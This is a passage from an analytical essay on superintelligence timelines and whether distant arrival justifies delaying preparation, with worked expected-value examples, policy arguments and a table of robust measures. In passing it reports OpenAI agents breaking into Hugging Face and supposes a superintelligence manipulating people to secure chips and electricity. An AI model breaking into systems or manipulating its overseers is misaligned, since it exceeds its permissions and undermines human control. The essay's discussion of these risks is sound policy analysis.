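Marx's main objection is that AI companies have an interest in what people believe about their technology. He describes them as unreliable narrators of where it is heading and thinks we should be cautious about their warnings. Companies that need billions of dollars from investors do benefit when people believe their products will soon outthink everyone, and even a warning about danger can make a product sound powerful. If a chief executive would say "superintelligence is near" 95% of the time when it is and 80% of the time when it isn't, the statement multiplies the odds that it is near by only about 1.2.

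Marx was responding to Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who on 8 September 2026 accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving superintelligence. NDTV reported that Coxon left before his shares in the company had vested, so the warning wasn't a way of raising their value. If someone like him would speak out 20% of the time when the danger is near and 4% of the time when it isn't, his statement multiplies the odds that it is near by five. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he believes what he says, but he is only one person and could be wrong, and many of his colleagues at Anthropic presumably shared his view.

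People can also have an interest in arguing for a late date. A company that wants to avoid regulation benefits if politicians think the danger is remote, and a researcher with a rival method benefits if people think language models are a dead end. A speaker's interest is most relevant when we have only their word, as with the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report, and much less relevant when outsiders can reproduce the result.

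### A test for "near" and "distant"

Claims about timing are worth arguing over if they name a milestone, give a probability of reaching it by some date, and identify an observation that would change that probability. Alexandr Wang's "Superintelligence is arriving" does none of this, and neither does the claim that AI is nowhere near human intelligence. The AI Futures Project does better because it defines a superhuman AI researcher and gives a year, though a number would be more useful than "likely".

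A sceptic could pass the test by saying, "I give a 10% chance that a system will meet DeepMind's definition of superintelligence by 2036. I would raise that to 30% if OpenAI's agents could do eight-hour research tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2027." Suppose the sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that the agents will reach that level in time. The forecast must then fall to 5% if they don't, because today's probability has to equal the weighted average of the later ones (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%). A sceptic who would stay at 10% if the agents fell short should give 14% today.

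Someone who gives the same milestone a 60% chance by 2030 must meet the same standard. If they would go up to 80% after seeing eight-hour tasks, and think they have an even chance of seeing them, they must be prepared to drop to 40% if they don't.

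## Whether a distant arrival would justify setting the question aside

A forecast that superintelligence is fifty years away justifies not worrying about it yet only with a further premise, for instance that preparing takes much less than fifty years or that work done now would be useless. People who make the forecast often add that nobody needs to worry yet, and debates often treat the two claims as one. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni surveyed other researchers and argued that the results refuted Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied, in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, that Etzioni hadn't addressed the reason for the book's influence.

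### Ng's comparison with Mars

The best-known argument for setting the question aside comes from Andrew Ng, who built AI systems at Google and then at the Chinese search company Baidu. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared preventing AI from turning evil to fighting overpopulation on Mars. He argued that in a few hundred years Mars might be crowded and polluted and people there might be dying, but nobody can usefully work on that now. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he applied the comparison to "evil superintelligence" and pointed out that people haven't landed on Mars yet.

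He argued that the danger may be hundreds or thousands of years away, and that it was so far off "that I don't know how to productively work on that". Not knowing how to work on a danger would be a good reason to wait even if the danger were much nearer. Somebody who foresaw computer viruses in 1850 could have done nothing useful about them, because the right precautions depend on how computers work.

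Both arguments have weakened since 2015, when Ng could point out that translation programs had read far more text than any person and still translated far worse. Few forecasters now expect superintelligence to take centuries, and engineers have real failures to study, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Part of Ng's second argument still holds, because lessons from those agents might not apply to a superintelligence built by another method.

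### The argument from lead time

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell answers Ng by arguing that when to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution takes to prepare as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. If deflecting it takes 20 years, work must start by 2049. If it takes 60, work should have started in 2009. Russell would start at once, because nobody can say in advance how long the work will take.

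He also thinks Ng chose the wrong comparison. Nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies are already spending huge sums on more capable AI. He suggests a closer comparison would be a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what anyone will breathe there. TIME's *Stuart Russell* retells another example from his book *Human Compatible*, in which a superior alien civilisation emails humanity that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years and gets an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office.

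The asteroid and alien examples show that distance alone is not a reason to put off dealing with a danger. They are easier cases than superintelligence, though, because the arrival is certain, and they don't show what to do about something with a 5% chance of arriving within fifty years. Astronomers also know how asteroids move, whereas nobody knows how a superintelligence would work.

Some preparation has to come early for other reasons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* discusses problems that people can't leave for a future superintelligence to solve, partly because some opportunities close early. For example, countries might find it easier to agree on how to share the benefits of superintelligence before they know which of them will build it.

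One reply is that people will have plenty of later chances to act. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls these chances checkpoints, and quotes Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer, "don't build one". Others point out that a superintelligence would need people to supply its chips and electricity until machines ran the whole economy. Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints before anyone builds a superintelligence are useful, but distrust the later ones, because such a system could manipulate people into giving it what it needs. Even the early checkpoints take preparation, because a government can stop a dangerous training run only if it knows about the run and has the legal power to intervene. It may need years to pass the necessary law and hire inspectors.

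Waiting for proof has a similar problem, because the proof may come too late to prepare. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) recommends putting present harms first and giving near-term catastrophe a low probability until there is concrete, replicable evidence of the abilities and failures it would require. If that evidence appears three years before superintelligence and preparation takes five, anyone who waits for it before preparing will finish two years late. The paper also found no sign of acceleration in data up to 2025, which predate METR's report on Anthropic.

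Even if planetary intelligence is distant, that is a poor reason to delay work on it. Superintelligence might arrive whether or not governments prepare for it, but a mature technosphere, in which people keep technology's effects within the planet's limits, will exist only after people have done the work to create it. Starting that work ten years later probably means finishing at least ten years later.

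### A worked example

Suppose a government is considering a programme of tests, inspections and emergency plans that takes five years to complete. It can start now or look at the question again in five years. If it waits and then starts, it won't be ready until ten years from now.

The numbers here are invented. The finished programme would avoid $1 trillion of harm on average, because it has a 10% chance of preventing a loss of $10 trillion. A half-finished programme would avoid half as much. Starting now instead of in five years costs an extra $100 billion, mostly because some early work will turn out to suit the wrong kind of AI.

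If superintelligence arrives within five years, the programme will on average be half finished if the government starts now, and not begun if it waits. If superintelligence arrives five to ten years from now, the programme will be finished in the first case and on average half finished in the second. Either way, starting now adds half a programme, worth $500 billion. After ten years it makes no difference. If $p$ is the chance of arrival within ten years, the government should start now if

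$$p \times \$500\text{ billion} > \$100\text{ billion}$$

so the decision flips at $p$ = 20%.

| Forecaster | Median arrival | Chance within ten years | Expected gain from starting now | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 years | 25% | $125 billion | Start |
| B | 12 years | 15% | $75 billion | Wait |
| C | 80 years | 2% | $10 billion | Wait |

Forecaster B expects superintelligence much sooner than A but has less reason to start preparing now. Like the earlier forecaster who was waiting for new hardware, B thinks an early arrival is unlikely, so a government that starts in five years will probably still be ready in time.

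The length of the preparation can reverse this. If the programme took twenty years, a five-year head start would complete an extra quarter of it, worth $250 billion, for any arrival between five and twenty years from now. Suppose B gives a 3% chance of arrival within five years. B's median is 12 years, which leaves a 47% chance of arrival between years five and twelve. Arrivals in that period alone contribute about $118 billion to the expected gain, so B should start now too.

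Ng's doubt about whether anyone can do useful work weakens the case for starting now more than his doubt about the date does. If the five-year programme had a 0.5% chance of preventing the loss instead of 10%, starting now would gain at most $25 billion even if superintelligence were certain to arrive within ten years, so no forecast of its arrival could justify the extra $100 billion.

Larger stakes have the opposite effect. The title of *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to critics who want less talk of existential risk, sums up the principle that a huge possible harm deserves attention even at a low probability. If the possible loss were a hundred times larger, the flipping point would fall from 20% to 0.2%, and even C should start. But the same reasoning could justify spending heavily to prevent almost any imaginable disaster, so relying on it requires good evidence that the spending would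 help.

### Banning what does not exist

A common objection to banning superintelligence is that legislators can't prohibit something nobody has built or can identify. Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, argues that no technical, scientific or legal definition would let a government determine when a model had become superintelligent. He fears that a ban would therefore stop all AI improvement while China carried on. He would rather enforce existing laws against fraud and hacking and add narrow ones where needed.

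Governments have banned things in advance. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited placing nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had done so. The lack of an agreed definition is a more serious obstacle to a ban on superintelligence. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear weapon, but the same AI system can count as superintelligent under one current definition and not under another. A company would also need to know before training a model whether the result would be illegal. A limit on computing power would be clear, but it could stop harmless models too.

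In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Persuasion, June 2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, thinks governments could enforce such a treaty because the supply chain is so narrow. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them, and satellites can easily spot the data centres. But he warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

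How much a distant arrival matters depends on why superintelligence is distant. If it needs far more computing power than anyone has, the first one will run in an enormous data centre that inspectors can find. If it needs a new idea, cheap hardware may be plentiful by the time someone has it, leaving inspectors little to look for. If the cost of computation fell fourfold each year, a computation that costs $10 billion today would cost about $10,000 in ten years. A long wait could therefore make a treaty harder to enforce, so even people who expect superintelligence to arrive late have a reason to negotiate early.

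A ban that covers only superintelligence would also have few drawbacks if superintelligence were eighty years away, since it would stop nobody until then. Miotti calls for this kind of ban in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, which says that ControlAI's draft American bill would let other AI development continue. According to Common Dreams, the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would also pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules are in place. That pause would have drawbacks immediately, however distant superintelligence is.

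### Warnings that speed up the race

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that those who announced that AGI was near wanted to slow AI companies down but gave them free publicity. Investors made the companies rich, and the White House came to think that language models were critical to the nation's survival. He suggests this is partly why Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth pressed Anthropic so aggressively to allow military uses that Dario Amodei had resisted. He also fears that people will ignore warnings about real AGI after hearing too many false alarms.

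It is hard to tell how much of this the warnings caused. Swoboda and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the investment, that ChatGPT made people both excited and worried about AI. But the effect Marcus describes is plausible, and even a correct warning could have it. In 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and their letter helped start the American bomb programme.

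This is a good argument against exaggerating how near AGI is, but a much weaker one for stopping preparation. A government that quietly trains inspectors because it sees a 15% chance of superintelligence within ten years does little to excite investors. Marcus himself wants society to work much harder on AI safety, and writes that "Even if we have 10-20 years, it's not a lot".

### Whether distant risks crowd out present ones

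In a 2017 talk, Ng also said that people were using hype about evil AI to hide the more serious problem of lost jobs (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the effects of AI, takes long-term risks seriously but thinks that disproportionate attention to superintelligence undermines regulation of existing models.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best direct test of whether warnings of an AI catastrophe distract people from present harms. In three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five news items about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Reading about catastrophic threats made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe,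 but didn't consistently reduce their concern about harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. All the groups thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read the catastrophic stories rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that was close to statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The larger third experiment found no such drop.

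The experiments measured what individuals think after reading a few headlines, but a legislature with time for one AI bill a year has to choose between subjects even if every voter cares about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that the finding does not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

The evidence about institutions is thinner. Swoboda and colleagues think the distraction argument is largely unsupported. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. The group points out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They add that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while concern about extinction rose. That concern could still have crowded out some interest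 in present harms, which might otherwise have grown even more. News outlets also still seem to cover present harms. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that news stories emphasize tangible harms to society, such as misinformation, more than research papers do.

The claim that people can worry about only one kind of risk looks wrong, but work on different risks will probably compete to some extent for money and officials' time. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be trade-offs. For instance, removing bias from training data might do little to prevent a catastrophe.

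### Measures for either forecast

Much useful preparation doesn't require knowing the date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends looking for actions that work reasonably well in many possible futures. It argues that if transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2050, a country that began preparing in the 2020s will still have better tests, more technical experts and more capacity to monitor AI. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that flawed, not very intelligent systems are more likely than a superintelligence to cause a disaster in settings such as nuclear weapons control, so work on their failures is worthwhile now.

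| Measure | If superintelligence is near | If it is decades away |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests of AI systems | Could reveal dangerous abilities before release | Still catch faults in ordinary products |
| Stronger computer security | Makes it harder for AI agents to break in or for thieves to copy a model | Still protects against human hackers |
| Technical experts in government | Can advise in an emergency | Can write and enforce better rules for ordinary AI |
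| Systems for monitoring large data centres | Let governments check a treaty | Mostly useful if superintelligence needs huge data centres |
| A pause in advanced AI development | Gives people more time to prepare | Delays benefits for little extra safety |

The first three would be worth doing even if AI turns out to be a normal technology that spreads slowly. The case for a pause depends much more on the date. If superintelligence is three years away, a two-year pause increases the time left to prepare by two-thirds, but if it is forty years away, the same pause adds only 5%. Someone might have a median estimate of forty years and still see a 10% chance of arrival in the next three. A pause would sacrifice a lot to guard against that early arrival, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much could be done in two extra years.
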